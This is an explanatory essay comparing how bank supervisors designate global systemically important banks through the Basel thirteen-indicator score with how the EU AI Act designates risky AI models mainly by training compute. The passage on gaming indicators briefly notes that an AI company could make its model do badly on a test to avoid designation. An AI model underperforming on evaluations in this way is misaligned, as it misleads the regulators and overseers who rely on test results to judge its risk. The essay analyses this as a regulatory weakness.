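# Training compute or a multi-indicator score: how to designate AI models that pose systemic risk

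## What designation is and what an indicator has to do

Designation is an official finding that a particular bank or AI model must meet requirements beyond those that apply to all banks or all models. Bank supervisors have used it worldwide since November 2011, when the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, named the first global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) gives the history. The European Union applied designation to AI in its AI Act of 2024. Part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk have heavier duties than other developers.

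Supervisors identify systemically important banks with a score built from thirteen indicators. For AI models, the EU relies mainly on one number, the amount of computation used in training, supplemented by a list of other criteria.

FSB (2025) lists four consequences of designation for G-SIBs: a larger capital buffer to absorb losses, a separate standard for total loss-absorbing capacity, plans for winding the group down in an orderly way, and stricter supervision of risk management and data. Under the Act, a company with a designated AI model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion (Heim and Koessler 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

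### Why regulators single out a few

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2019), the chapter of the international banking standards that contains the scoring method, opens with the argument for designating banks. A bank that maximises its own returns has no reason to count the damage its collapse would do to other banks or to foreign economies. If investors also expect the government to step in, they have less reason to watch how much risk the bank takes, which makes trouble more likely, and taxpayers may then pay for the rescue. Few banks are in this position. The Committee scores at least 75 a year, and the 2026 list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) has 29, according to Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*.

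Something similar may hold for AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces much of the danger to a few decisions by the leading companies, such as whether to start a very large training run or release a model. The harms in question are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems, all of which affect people beyond a company's customers.

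Strict rules for everyone would be expensive. Start-ups and university groups would have to evaluate models that pose no danger on this scale, and the regulator would have to check their reports. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, accept that a regulator may limit its rules to spare small firms, give companies a clear threshold, or spend enforcement money where it does the most good. But they want the law to state openly that these are policy reasons. The threshold shows which models the regulator has decided to examine, and a model below it may still be dangerous.

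### Proxies, cut-offs and the two errors

A regulator would like to know an AI model's harm potential, which is the damage it could cause or help people cause, regardless of how likely that damage is. Nobody can measure this directly, so regulators use indicators, which are measurable quantities such as a bank's total exposures or a model's number of users. An indicator that stands in for something unmeasurable is a proxy. Several indicators combined with set weights make a composite score, and the value at which designation begins is the cut-off.

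A rule of this kind can miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. A possible miss is ESM3, a model trained on biological sequences. The Act applies only to models with "significant generality", which the legislators left undefined, and it is unclear whether a biology model qualifies. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the fullest argument that it should. It goes through the criteria that the Act associates with systemic risk and finds that ESM3 meets many of them. This is a legal argument about coverage and does not prove that ESM3 has done or will do harm. As an example of the opposite error, Hacker and colleagues point to a model that took a great deal of computation to train but that hardly anyone has built anything with.

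Moving the cut-off reduces one error only by increasing the other. Heim and Koessler describe this trade-off for training compute. A cut-off above every existing model focuses attention on the next generation, whose abilities are hardest to predict, and may miss dangerous models already in use. A cut-off well below the best current models leaves a margin of safety but makes many companies do paperwork for models that turn out to pose little risk. To reduce both errors at once, a regulator needs a better indicator or a review of individual cases. Both regimes allow some review of this kind. Supervisors may add a bank whose score falls short, and an AI company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the compute cut-off.

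The amount of error that is tolerable depends on the duties that designation triggers. As a rule of thumb, Heim and Koessler suggest that a crude proxy should trigger only light and reversible duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, while burdensome safeguards should wait for better evidence. By that standard, testing a harmless model because it met a compute threshold does limited damage.

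### Training compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Roughly 53,000 of these chips would take a week at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's cut-off.

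More compute has tended to produce more capable models because it allows a larger model, more training data or both. Researchers found that a model's prediction errors shrink in a regular way as compute grows, a pattern called scaling laws, and that models with smaller errors usually perform better on practical tasks. These findings describe past models and have exceptions. Larger models did worse on some tasks, at least for a while, and some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. Hacker and colleagues add that progress in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward, had put the compute rule in doubt before the EU had properly implemented it.

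### Four tests for an indicator

A useful indicator tracks harm, can be measured before the harm happens, can be checked by outsiders and is cheap to collect. Heim and Koessler judge training compute by similar criteria, and also consider how hard an indicator is to game and whether it singles out developers who can afford the extra duties.

For AI, the hardest requirement for an indicator to meet is that it track harm. A bank's size is linked fairly directly to the harm its distress would cause, because competitors cannot quickly replace a very large bank's services and its distress does more to shake confidence in other banks. Training compute is linked to risk only through a chain of loose connections, from compute to prediction error, from error to capabilities, and from capabilities to risk. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and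 how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler concede that this makes compute a "very crude proxy", and they cite a 2024 critique by Hooker, who doubts the link altogether and expects compute cut-offs to go out of date quickly. Heim and Koessler still argue that no other indicator works better as a first filter.

Koessler and colleagues set out three indicators, each closer to harm than the last: training compute, tests of what a model can do, and direct estimates of risk. In US aviation, risk can be estimated directly, and the regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, the estimates are too unreliable for such a limit. Capability tests are easier to carry out than risk estimates, but evaluators disagree about what counts as an adequate test and can rarely prove that a model lacks a capability. Koessler also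 co-wrote the paper with Heim, so the agreement between the two papers is less independent than it looks.

Compute has the advantage of being available early. Because large training runs are expensive, developers plan them months ahead and can estimate the FLOP before a run begins. Capability tests need a model that is at least partly trained, and nobody can count users until the model is on the market. Bank supervisors work with older data. The FSB's 2025 list uses data from the end of 2024, and the resulting capital requirements start in January 2027. A two-year delay does little harm when a bank's business changes gradually, but an AI company may have replaced its main model more than once in that time.

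The bank score is unusually easy for outsiders to check. With each year's list, Basel Committee (2025) publishes the values that individual banks reported and the totals for the whole sample, so anyone can repeat the division. Heim and Koessler say that a company that rents out chips could confirm how much computing a developer used for training without seeing the model's design or training data, but they do not report a regulator doing this. To check capability tests, an outsider needs access to the model and the expertise to run the tests again.

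Developers can report training compute with little effort because they already calculate it for budgeting, whereas thorough capability testing takes specialists and time. Compute also rises with a developer's resources. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP cost ten times as much. These estimates assume an optimistic price and exclude staff and earlier experiments. As prices fall, more small developers can afford the same run each year, so a given amount of compute becomes a weaker sign of a developer's resources.

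Companies may also game the indicators, and a score copied from bank regulation could easily hide how banks and AI models differ in this respect. The Basel Committee wants banks to respond to the score, because a bank that cuts its foreign claims or its links with other banks to hold less capital also becomes less dangerous to the rest of the system. An AI company that arranges for its model to do badly on a test changes only the test result. Training compute is closer to the bank indicators, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model, although better methods can make up for the reduction.

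### Two meanings of "systemic"

In finance, "systemic" refers to breakdowns of a whole system as opposed to its parts. The Basel Committee narrowed this to how much damage a bank's failure would do to the global financial system and the wider economy. It compares its measure to loss given default, the share of a loan that a lender loses if the borrower stops paying, and deliberately leaves out the probability of default. JPMorgan heads the 2026 list because of the damage its failure could do, not because it is judged to be badly run or likely to fail. Supervisors who want to depart from the score may likewise consider only the impact of a failure.

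Leaving out probability makes sense because the remedy, extra capital, makes failure less likely. The Committee measures the damage a failure would cause and then requires a lower chance of failure where that damage would be greater.

The EU's legislators defined the term differently. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the Union market, either through the model's reach (how widely people and businesses use it) or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread along the value chain, from the model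 into the products that other firms build on it.

The general definition of risk includes probability, but the classification hardly uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above the compute cut-off, or if the Commission finds its capabilities or impact equivalent. In *Recital 111* of the preamble, the legislators wrote that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" and called training compute "one of the relevant approximations". Hacker and colleagues think that high capabilities alone should not be enough, since a leading model with nearly perfect safeguards would then count as a systemic risk. The law's purpose supports their view, but the wording of the article and the recital is easier to read as making high capabilities sufficient.

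Their larger objection is to the comparison with "the most advanced" models. As better models appear, an older one can drop out of the category even though its uses and dangers have not changed. Bank scores are also relative, because they are shares of a total, but a bank whose share shrinks does matter less to the system. An AI model that can help someone build a weapon keeps that ability when a stronger model comes out. For some kinds of misuse, the older model then adds little to what a criminal could get elsewhere, but this is not true of all misuse. Hacker and colleagues cite image models well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures of real people.

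Banks and models also do harm in different ways. A bank endangers others by ceasing to function, so the Basel indicators measure how much others depend on it. A model can do damage by failing, for instance by spreading the same error through hiring and lending at hundreds of firms, or by working exactly as a malicious user wants. Reach bears on the harm from failure, while capability bears on the harm from misuse. The EU already uses reach in its Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, which imposes special duties from 45 million monthly users in the Union, however sophisticated the platform is. Hacker and colleagues prefer that law's treatment of systemic risk. They also fault the AI Act for assessing models one at a time, when research on finance has concentrated on interaction and several models trained on similar data could fail together.

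The Basel Committee scores the consolidated group, a parent bank with all its subsidiaries, whereas the EU classifies one model at a time. A bank therefore cannot lower its score by moving business between subsidiaries, but if a company offered five models, each below the compute cut-off, none would meet the presumption, however many people used the five together. A model's boundaries are also harder to define than a banking group's, because developers and their customers keep adjusting finished models for new purposes, which is called fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would exclude fine-tuning from the compute count because so many versions of each model exist, but the EU's legislators chose to include fine-tuning done before release.

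## The Basel score for global banks

A bank's score is roughly its average share of the business done by the world's large banks. For each of thirteen indicators, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of banks, then average the results with fixed weights. A bank that averages 1.3% or more becomes a G-SIB. The result depends heavily on which indicators the Basel Committee chose and on the cap it placed on one category.

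### The sample and the indicators

The sample stands in for the global banking sector. Under the Basel Committee's rules, it contains the 75 largest banks by total exposures, every bank that was a G-SIB the year before (unless supervisors agree on a compelling reason to drop it), and any bank that a national supervisor adds. Total exposures, the size measure in the Basel leverage ratio, include a bank's assets, derivatives and commitments to lend. At the end of 2024 the sample had about 80 banks, 19 of them Chinese and 12 American, according to the Basel Committee's web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

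Smaller banks with exposures above €200 billion publish the same figures but receive no score and do not count towards the totals. Walker (2026) calculates in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* that raising the threshold to €350 billion would shrink this group by 60%.

The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20% of the score. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability come from a 2009 report to the G20 governments by the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the FSB. The Basel Committee added cross-border activity because the extra capital requirement would apply internationally, and complexity because a complicated bank is harder to wind up.

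Size has a single indicator, total exposures. Cross-jurisdictional activity covers a bank's claims on and debts to parties in other countries, since authorities in several countries would have to coordinate if it failed. Interconnectedness covers lending to and borrowing from other financial institutions, and the securities the bank has issued, all of which can spread losses between institutions. Substitutability covers services that customers could not quickly get elsewhere: custody (safekeeping of securities), payments, underwriting (selling new shares and bonds to investors on behalf of the issuer) and trading. Complexity covers privately traded derivatives, assets with no observable market price (Level 3 assets), and certain securities that a bank might have to sell cheaply in a crisis.

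The table gives the current weights and the sample totals for the end of 2024. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of each activity adds one point to a bank's final score.

| Category | Indicator | Weight | Sample total (€bn) | Amount worth one point (€bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 112,282 | 56 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims | 10% | 26,525 | 27 |
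| | Liabilities | 10% | 21,778 | 22 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,305 | 17 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,117 | 17 |
| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 20,204 | 30 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | 227,864 | 342 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 3,448,906 | 5,173 |
| | Underwriting | 3.33% | 9,105 | 27 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 242,670 in fixed income; 250,876 in equities and other securities | 728 and 753 together |
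| Complexity | Face value of privately traded derivatives | 6.67% | 715,872 | 1,074 |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 756 | 1.1 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 4,445 | 6.7 |

### From shares to a capital requirement

To score a bank on an indicator, supervisors divide its amount by the sample total and multiply by 10,000, which expresses the share in basis points. A bank with 3% of all exposures scores 300 for size. They average the indicator scores within each category, giving underwriting and trading volume half the weight of custody and payments. The final score is the average of the five category scores, rounded to a whole number:

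score = (size + cross-jurisdictional + interconnectedness + substitutability, at most 500 + complexity) ÷ 5

The Committee set the limit of 500 in 2013. It had run the method on three years of data and found that substitutability counted for more than intended at banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. The limit prevents substitutability from adding more than 100 points to the final score.

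Banks with 130 points or more are G-SIBs, and supervisors sort them into 100-point bands, called buckets, that set how much extra capital they must hold. The requirement is a percentage of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are), and banks must meet it with common equity, chiefly shareholders' money. A score of 130 to 229 adds 1.0%, 230 to 329 adds 1.5%, 330 to 429 adds 2.0%, and 430 to 529 adds 2.5%. The fifth bucket, from 530 to 629, is empty and adds 3.5%, a larger step meant to discourage banks from growing into it. If a bank entered it, the Committee would add another bucket above.

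A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs another €5 billion of common equity when its score rises from 229 to 230, but no additional equity when it rises from 230 to 329.

### A worked example

The Basel Committee illustrates the method with an invented bank, using the twelve indicators that applied before the Committee added trading volume. The bank has €2 trillion of the sample's €80 trillion in exposures, so its share is 2.5% and its size score is 250. It also holds €20 trillion of the sample's €100 trillion in custody assets, so its custody score is 2,000.

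| Category | Indicator scores | Average | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Interconnectedness | 300, 125, 200 | 208.3 | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | 500, 2,000, 10 | 836.6 | 500 |
| Complexity | 375, 400, 400 | 391.6 | 391.6 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 75, 50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

The five category scores average 282.5, which rounds up to 283. The Committee drops the decimals in its table, so averaging the printed figures gives slightly less. The bank falls in the second bucket, so its extra capital requirement is 1.5%.

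Without the cap, the same bank would score 350 and need a capital surcharge of 2.0%. Even with the cap, substitutability gives it 100 points, twice as many as size. The bank could double its custody business without adding a point, because its substitutability score is already far above the limit. A weakness of the cap is that it removes a bank's incentive to shrink the activities in which it is hardest to replace.

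The Risk.net article *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges* found that JPMorgan and Citigroup would have faced higher Basel requirements without the cap on substitutability scores, and attributed the cap's continued use to a stalled review. Under the standard, the next review will look for another way to measure substitutability so that the cap can be removed. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on its review of the method and published final rules against window dressing, the practice of shrinking a balance sheet shortly before the reporting date.

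### The 2018 revision

The Committee agreed the current version of the method in July 2018, and supervisors first applied it to data for the end of 2021 (Financial Stability Board, 2025). The most visible change was the new trading volume indicator. Underwriting measures how much a bank helps issuers sell new securities, and trading volume measures how much it helps investors buy and sell existing ones. The two now share the 6.67% weight that underwriting used to have alone, so underwriting's weight fell to 3.33%.

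The revision also added insurance subsidiaries to six of the indicators, including total exposures and Level 3 assets. Some countries already counted these subsidiaries in a banking group's figures and others did not, which made the scores hard to compare across borders.

The invented bank would still score 283 under the new weights, assuming it has no insurance business. Its custody and payments shares alone put it above the cap of 500 for substitutability, so its trading volume could not change the result.

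### How large a bank has to be

A bank with 1.3% of every total would score exactly 130 points, the cut-off. At the end of 2024 that meant about €1.46 trillion of total exposures, €3 trillion of assets in custody, €9.3 trillion of derivatives at face value and just under €10 billion of Level 3 assets. Real banks are never so evenly spread, and a bank with little business outside lending has to be much larger to reach the cut-off. If it had no share in the other indicators, it would need 6.5% of total exposures, or €7.3 trillion.

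About €1.1 billion of Level 3 assets, which are hard to value, adds as much to a bank's score as €56 billion of total exposures. This ratio comes from the equal weights and the sample banks' much smaller total holdings of Level 3 assets. A bank can therefore lower its score by selling a small portfolio of these assets, while cutting ordinary lending barely changes it. The method doesn't test whether a euro of Level 3 assets does fifty times as much damage in a bank failure as a euro of loans.

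The amounts also change every year. The Committee first planned to keep the totals fixed for three years to give banks a stable target. It dropped the plan because it could not neutralise exchange-rate movements and because banks' scores might jump when the totals were updated. The cut-off of 130 has not changed since the Committee set it using data for the end of 2012. Total exposures in the sample grew by 69% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, so 1.3% of the total rose from €862 billion to €1.46 trillion. Over the same period, the custody total more than doubled, while the derivatives total grew by only 12%.

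Because the score is relative, all the banks could double their business without changing any score, although the system as a whole might then be more fragile. By contrast, more models cross a fixed FLOP threshold every year as developers spend more on training, even if each model's position relative to its competitors stays the same.

### Size against score

Size counts directly for only a fifth of the score, but it also affects the rest because all thirteen indicators are amounts rather than ratios. A bank with a larger balance sheet will usually have more cross-border claims, payments and derivatives. The twelve indicators other than size matter most when two banks of similar size do different kinds of business.

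France and Britain offer a close comparison. Mones, Hayes and Bashir (2026), in *Europe's 50 largest banks by assets, 2026*, put BNP Paribas first with $3.279 trillion at the end of 2025, HSBC second with $3.212 trillion and Crédit Agricole third with $3.149 trillion. Only 2% separates Crédit Agricole from HSBC, yet on the 2026 list HSBC is in the third bucket and Crédit Agricole in the second. (Total assets differ somewhat from the Committee's total exposures, so this is a comparison of approximate size.)

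The gap is wider at the top of the world ranking. China's four largest banks are also the four largest in the world by assets, according to S&P Global (2025). JPMorgan is smaller than all four but has the highest score of any bank. Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) is one bucket below JPMorgan, and the other three are two buckets below, behind smaller banks such as Citigroup and HSBC.

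Two invented banks show how this can happen. Suppose a domestic lender has 5% of all exposures, or €5.6 trillion, but only 1% of everything else. It scores 500 for size and 100 in each of the other four categories, and the average of 180 puts it in the lowest bucket. A bank with 3.5% of exposures, or €3.9 trillion, and 5% of everything else scores 470, which puts it in the fourth bucket. On the Committee's reasoning, the smaller bank would be harder to replace or wind up, because it handles much more of the world's cross-border business, payments and trading. China's big banks are more like the first bank than JPMorgan is, since they mainly take deposits and lend at home.

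### The custody banks

Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and State Street are the clearest cases of banks with small balance sheets and high scores. Both are G-SIBs, although they are far smaller than Lloyds, Intesa Sanpaolo or China Merchants Bank, which are in the sample but are not G-SIBs. The main business of BNY and State Street is custody. They hold shares and bonds for pension funds and asset managers, keep the records, settle trades, and collect interest and dividends. The securities belong to the clients, so they do not appear among the custodian's own assets and hardly affect its total exposures.

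If a large custodian stopped working, its clients would still own their securities but might be unable to sell them or use them as collateral for some time, because moving the records of trillions of euros' worth of assets to a competitor would be slow. A ranking by balance sheet size would miss this danger.

A bank that specialises in custody can be designated with less than a third of the exposures needed by a bank that scores equally in all five categories. Custody counts for a third of the substitutability category, so a bank with 15% of all assets under custody, about €34 trillion, reaches the category's cap of 500 on custody alone. That gives it 100 points. It needs 30 more to be designated, which it gets if its scores in the other four categories average 37.5, equivalent to 0.375% of the total in each. For size, this is €421 billion of exposures, compared with €1.46 trillion for the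 bank with equal scores.

The cap also means that no bank can become a G-SIB through substitutability alone, because 100 points is below the 130-point cut-off. A dominant custodian with hardly any balance sheet, cross-border business or complex assets would be designated only if supervisors used their discretion to add it.

Training compute doesn't measure how many hospitals, banks or software products would stop working if a model failed, just as a balance sheet doesn't measure how much others depend on a bank. A model trained with modest compute but used in thousands of products could be in a similar position to State Street, and a rule based on compute alone would miss it.

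### Why thirteen indicators and not a model

The Committee considered using a statistical model to estimate how much each bank adds to systemic risk. It decided that such models were at a very early stage, that their results might not be robust, and that they could miss some aspects of a bank's importance to the system. It argued that several indicators together cover more of these aspects, are fairly simple, and are more robust than either a model or a few market variables. The text in force since 2021 keeps this argument for indicators but omits the footnote about the immaturity of models.

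The example of the custody banks supports the case against using only a few indicators. The case against using models to measure banks' systemic importance is weaker today than in 2011, when the Committee first published the method, because researchers have had time to improve the models and compare their results with the score. Indicators still have the practical advantage that a bank can see in advance how a transaction will change its score, which it can't do with a model that relies on share prices.

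Nearly all of the thirteen indicators also rise with a bank's size, so they are less independent than their number suggests. The 20% weights rest on judgment, and the standard does not derive them from evidence on past failures. The Committee added the cap after finding that some banks ranked higher than it had intended. This was reasonable, but it means that the score partly reproduces the Committee's earlier views about which banks matter. A composite score for AI models would also partly reproduce regulators' views, and regulators have much less experience to base those views on.

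Supervisors can also depart from the result, though the Committee wants them to do so only in exceptional cases. They may use additional indicators and information that is hard to quantify, such as a major restructuring. National authorities propose changes, the Committee makes recommendations, and the FSB and the national authorities make the final decision together.

A bank's home supervisor needs stronger arguments to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while the reverse is true for supervisors in other countries. The Committee's stated reason is that its standards are minimums. The rule also guards against supervisors going easy on their own banks or burdening foreign competitors.

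### The second formula in the United States

American G-SIBs must calculate two scores under a rule the Federal Reserve adopted in 2015. The first follows the Basel method. The second replaces substitutability with a measure of how much the bank depends on short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed for less than a year from other financial firms and large investors. The bank must meet the higher of the two resulting requirements, which is usually the one from the second score.

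Short-term wholesale funding can disappear within days when lenders become nervous. A bank that loses it may have to sell assets quickly, which pushes down their prices and causes losses at other banks that hold them. The measure therefore reflects both the damage a failure could do and the likelihood of one, whereas the Basel score is meant to leave out likelihood. The Basel Committee's original 2011 method included a wholesale funding ratio under interconnectedness, but the 2013 version replaced it with securities outstanding.

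The American formula also multiplies a bank's amounts by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by each year's sample totals, so a bank's second score rises when the whole industry expands or prices go up, even if its share stays the same. The choice of formula can therefore matter as much as the choice of indicators.

In 2026 American regulators proposed recalibrating this surcharge as part of a larger package of capital rules, described in Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*. The package was still not final on 1 December 2026, when EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported testimony by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, that the central bank was preparing to complete it.

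### The 2026 list

The FSB published its latest list on 25 November 2026, using data for the end of 2025. It has the same 29 banks as the year before, and only two of them changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up from the second to the third, which raises its extra capital from 1.5% to 2%. The Japanese group MUFG moved down from the second to the first, and its requirement falls from 1.5% to 1%. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, gives the full allocation:

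| Bucket | Extra capital | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, BNY, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

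The Federal Reserve sets the actual requirements for the eight American banks, so these percentages are only their Basel figures. Increases take effect on 1 January 2028, more than a year after publication. A reduction such as MUFG's applies immediately unless the national authority delays it.

The list's membership last changed in 2023, when Bank of Communications joined and Credit Suisse and UniCredit left (Gandel, 2026). Banks move between buckets more often, which the FSB attributes mostly to changes in their activities. Complexity had the largest effect on scores in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Bank of America and ICBC moved up to the third bucket and Deutsche Bank moved down to the first.

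## Testing the bank score against market measures and bank failures

The Basel Committee chose its indicators and weights by judgment, so researchers have looked for outside evidence that banks with high scores would do more damage if they failed. They cannot observe this damage in advance, and when a bank fails, other shocks usually hit the economy at the same time. Most studies therefore compare the scores with estimates of a bank's importance based on share prices. A few look at banks that failed. The scores and the share-price estimates agree only loosely, partly because of weaknesses in the share-price estimates.

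### A market measure of impact

The market measure closest to the Committee's idea of impact is ΔCoVaR, proposed by the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier. It builds on value at risk, the loss that an investment exceeds only rarely. If a share index has a 99% daily value at risk of 3%, it loses more than 3% on about one trading day in a hundred. CoVaR is the market's value at risk when a particular bank is in distress, meaning that its shares are having one of their worst days. ΔCoVaR is that figure minus the market's value at risk when the bank is having an ordinary day.

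A study published by the European Central Bank (ECB), Busch, Cappelletti and colleagues (2021), in *How useful is market information for the identification of G-SIBs?*, calculates it as a product:

ΔCoVaR = sensitivity × (bank's loss on a very bad day − bank's loss on a median day)

The sensitivity comes from a quantile regression, which fits a line to the worst outcomes instead of the average ones. Suppose a bank's shares lose 6% on a very bad day and stay flat on a median day. If the market's bad-day loss grows by 0.4 percentage points for each point the bank loses, the bank's ΔCoVaR is 2.4 percentage points.

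SRISK, another widely used measure, runs in the opposite direction. It estimates how much capital a bank itself would lack after a market crash, usually a 40% fall over six months, if it needed equity worth 8% of its assets:

SRISK = 8% × (equity after the crash + debts) − equity after the crash

For example, a bank might have €950 billion of debts and shares worth €50 billion that would lose 60% of their value in the crash. It would then have €20 billion of equity but need €77.6 billion, so its SRISK is €57.6 billion.

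The Basel score is meant to identify banks whose failure would hurt everyone else, whereas a high SRISK identifies a bank that a crisis would hurt badly. Busch and colleagues therefore prefer to test the score against ΔCoVaR, which measures the market's losses when a bank is in distress. Some earlier studies used SRISK, and their results are harder to interpret because they mix a bank's impact with its weakness.

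ΔCoVaR still measures correlation, so if a property slump hits a bank and the whole market on the same day, the bank's ΔCoVaR goes up even though the bank did not cause the market's losses. The measure also combines every route by which losses spread, so a supervisor who sees a high value cannot tell whether lending links, forced sales or shared investments explain it. Busch and colleagues discuss work by Löffler and Raupach, who found cases in which a bank that became larger or riskier had a lower ΔCoVaR. Busch and colleagues doubt this happens much among the largest banks, and they think a bank is unlikely to deliberately make its share price more volatile to lower its capital requirement.

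### How far the two rankings agree

Busch and colleagues started with 85 banks from the Basel sample and dropped twelve, including Rabobank and Crédit Mutuel, because they lacked market data. For the other 73, they estimated ΔCoVaR from daily share prices over a three-year moving window, using the MSCI World share index as a proxy for the world economy. They then converted each bank's ΔCoVaR into a share of the total, as the Committee does with its indicators, and compared the results with the G-SIB scores for 2014 to 2018.

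The correlation was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It rose to 0.30 when Busch and colleagues left out Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China. Shares in these three banks tended to rise on days when world markets fell sharply, which would imply that their failure would help the world economy. Busch and colleagues attribute this to the choice of index. The table shows the correlations without the three banks.

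| | Correlation with ΔCoVaR | Correlation with the G-SIB score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Interconnectedness | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Substitutability | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Complexity | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| G-SIB score | 0.30 | 1.00 |

If the banks with the highest ΔCoVaR had been designated each year, in the same number as on the official list, an average of 58% would have been actual G-SIBs. G-SIBs make up about two fifths of the banks in the comparison, so picking banks at random would give an overlap of about 40%. Share prices therefore provide only weak support for the official list.

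Ten banks made the ΔCoVaR list at least three times in years when they were not G-SIBs. Five of them were Canadian: Bank of Montreal, Bank of Nova Scotia, CIBC, Royal Bank of Canada and Toronto Dominion. The others included the American banks PNC and US Bancorp. Royal Bank of Canada and Toronto Dominion have since become G-SIBs, but the other eight are not on the 2026 G-SIB list. Among 65 banks ranked by ΔCoVaR in 2018, the Nordic bank Nordea came first and JPMorgan 21st. Deutsche Bank, which had the fourth-highest G-SIB score that year, came 54th.

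Few supervisors would believe that Nordea's failure would do more harm than JPMorgan's, so the ranking probably contains a good deal of noise. Its changes from year to year suggest the same. The correlation between a bank's ΔCoVaR score in one year and the next was 0.62, against 0.99 for the G-SIB score. Using all past share prices instead of three years' worth raised the figure to 0.96 but made the score slower to react to news. Busch and colleagues also tried other versions of the calculation, such as replacing the world index with an index of bank shares. These changes hardly affected the average agreement with the G-SIB list, but they shifted the positions of individual banks, sometimes by a lot.

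They conclude that supervisors should not use ΔCoVaR to designate banks, though it might prompt a closer look at a bank that the score misses. This is a sensible reading of their results, because a bank could hardly plan its capital around a ranking that depends on which share index the supervisor picks. The low correlation is weaker evidence about the G-SIB score itself, because it could come from errors in the score, errors in ΔCoVaR or both.

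### The weights that share prices would support

Busch and colleagues then used the same data to ask which indicators deserve the most weight, following a method that Passmore and von Hafften developed at the Federal Reserve. They first removed the part of each indicator that size explains, because all the indicators rise with size. They grouped the remainder into three factors (capital-market business, cross-border business, and custody and payments) and discarded the indicators that added little. Finally, they estimated how strongly size and the three factors were associated with ΔCoVaR and converted the results into weights.

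| Indicators | Basel weight at the time | Weight from ΔCoVaR | Weight from ΔCoVaR with the three Chinese banks included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | 20% | 27% | 0% |
| Cross-border claims and liabilities | 20% | 43% | 54% |
| Underwriting | 6.7% | 10% | 17% |
| Privately traded derivatives | 6.7% | 10% | 16% |
| Custody | 6.7% | 5% | 7% |
| Payments | 6.7% | 5% | 6% |
| The five other indicators | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |

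The most robust result is that cross-border business should have a weight above its current 20%. It gets the largest weight whether or not the Chinese banks are included, and it has the highest correlation with ΔCoVaR. The weight on size is fragile, since it is either 27% or zero depending on whether three banks are included. The five indicators with zero weight include all three measures of interconnectedness, but this does not show that links between banks are harmless. Interconnectedness is so closely correlated with size (0.89) that it adds almost no information once size is included.

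All these weights come from a weak relationship, in which size and the three factors together explain about 15% of the variation in ΔCoVaR. When Passmore and von Hafften used SRISK instead of ΔCoVaR, size and international business again received the most weight, but capital-market business got none, and custody and payments got slightly negative weights. The weights therefore depend partly on which market measure is used.

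The new weights would change very little. With them, 89% of the designated banks stay the same and the rank correlation with the official scores is 0.94. A bank that is large on one indicator tends to be large on the others, so changing the weights usually has little effect on its score. Better weights would not repair the G-SIB score, and the Committee's critics and defenders may have spent too much effort on the choice of 20% weights.

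### How much of the score is size

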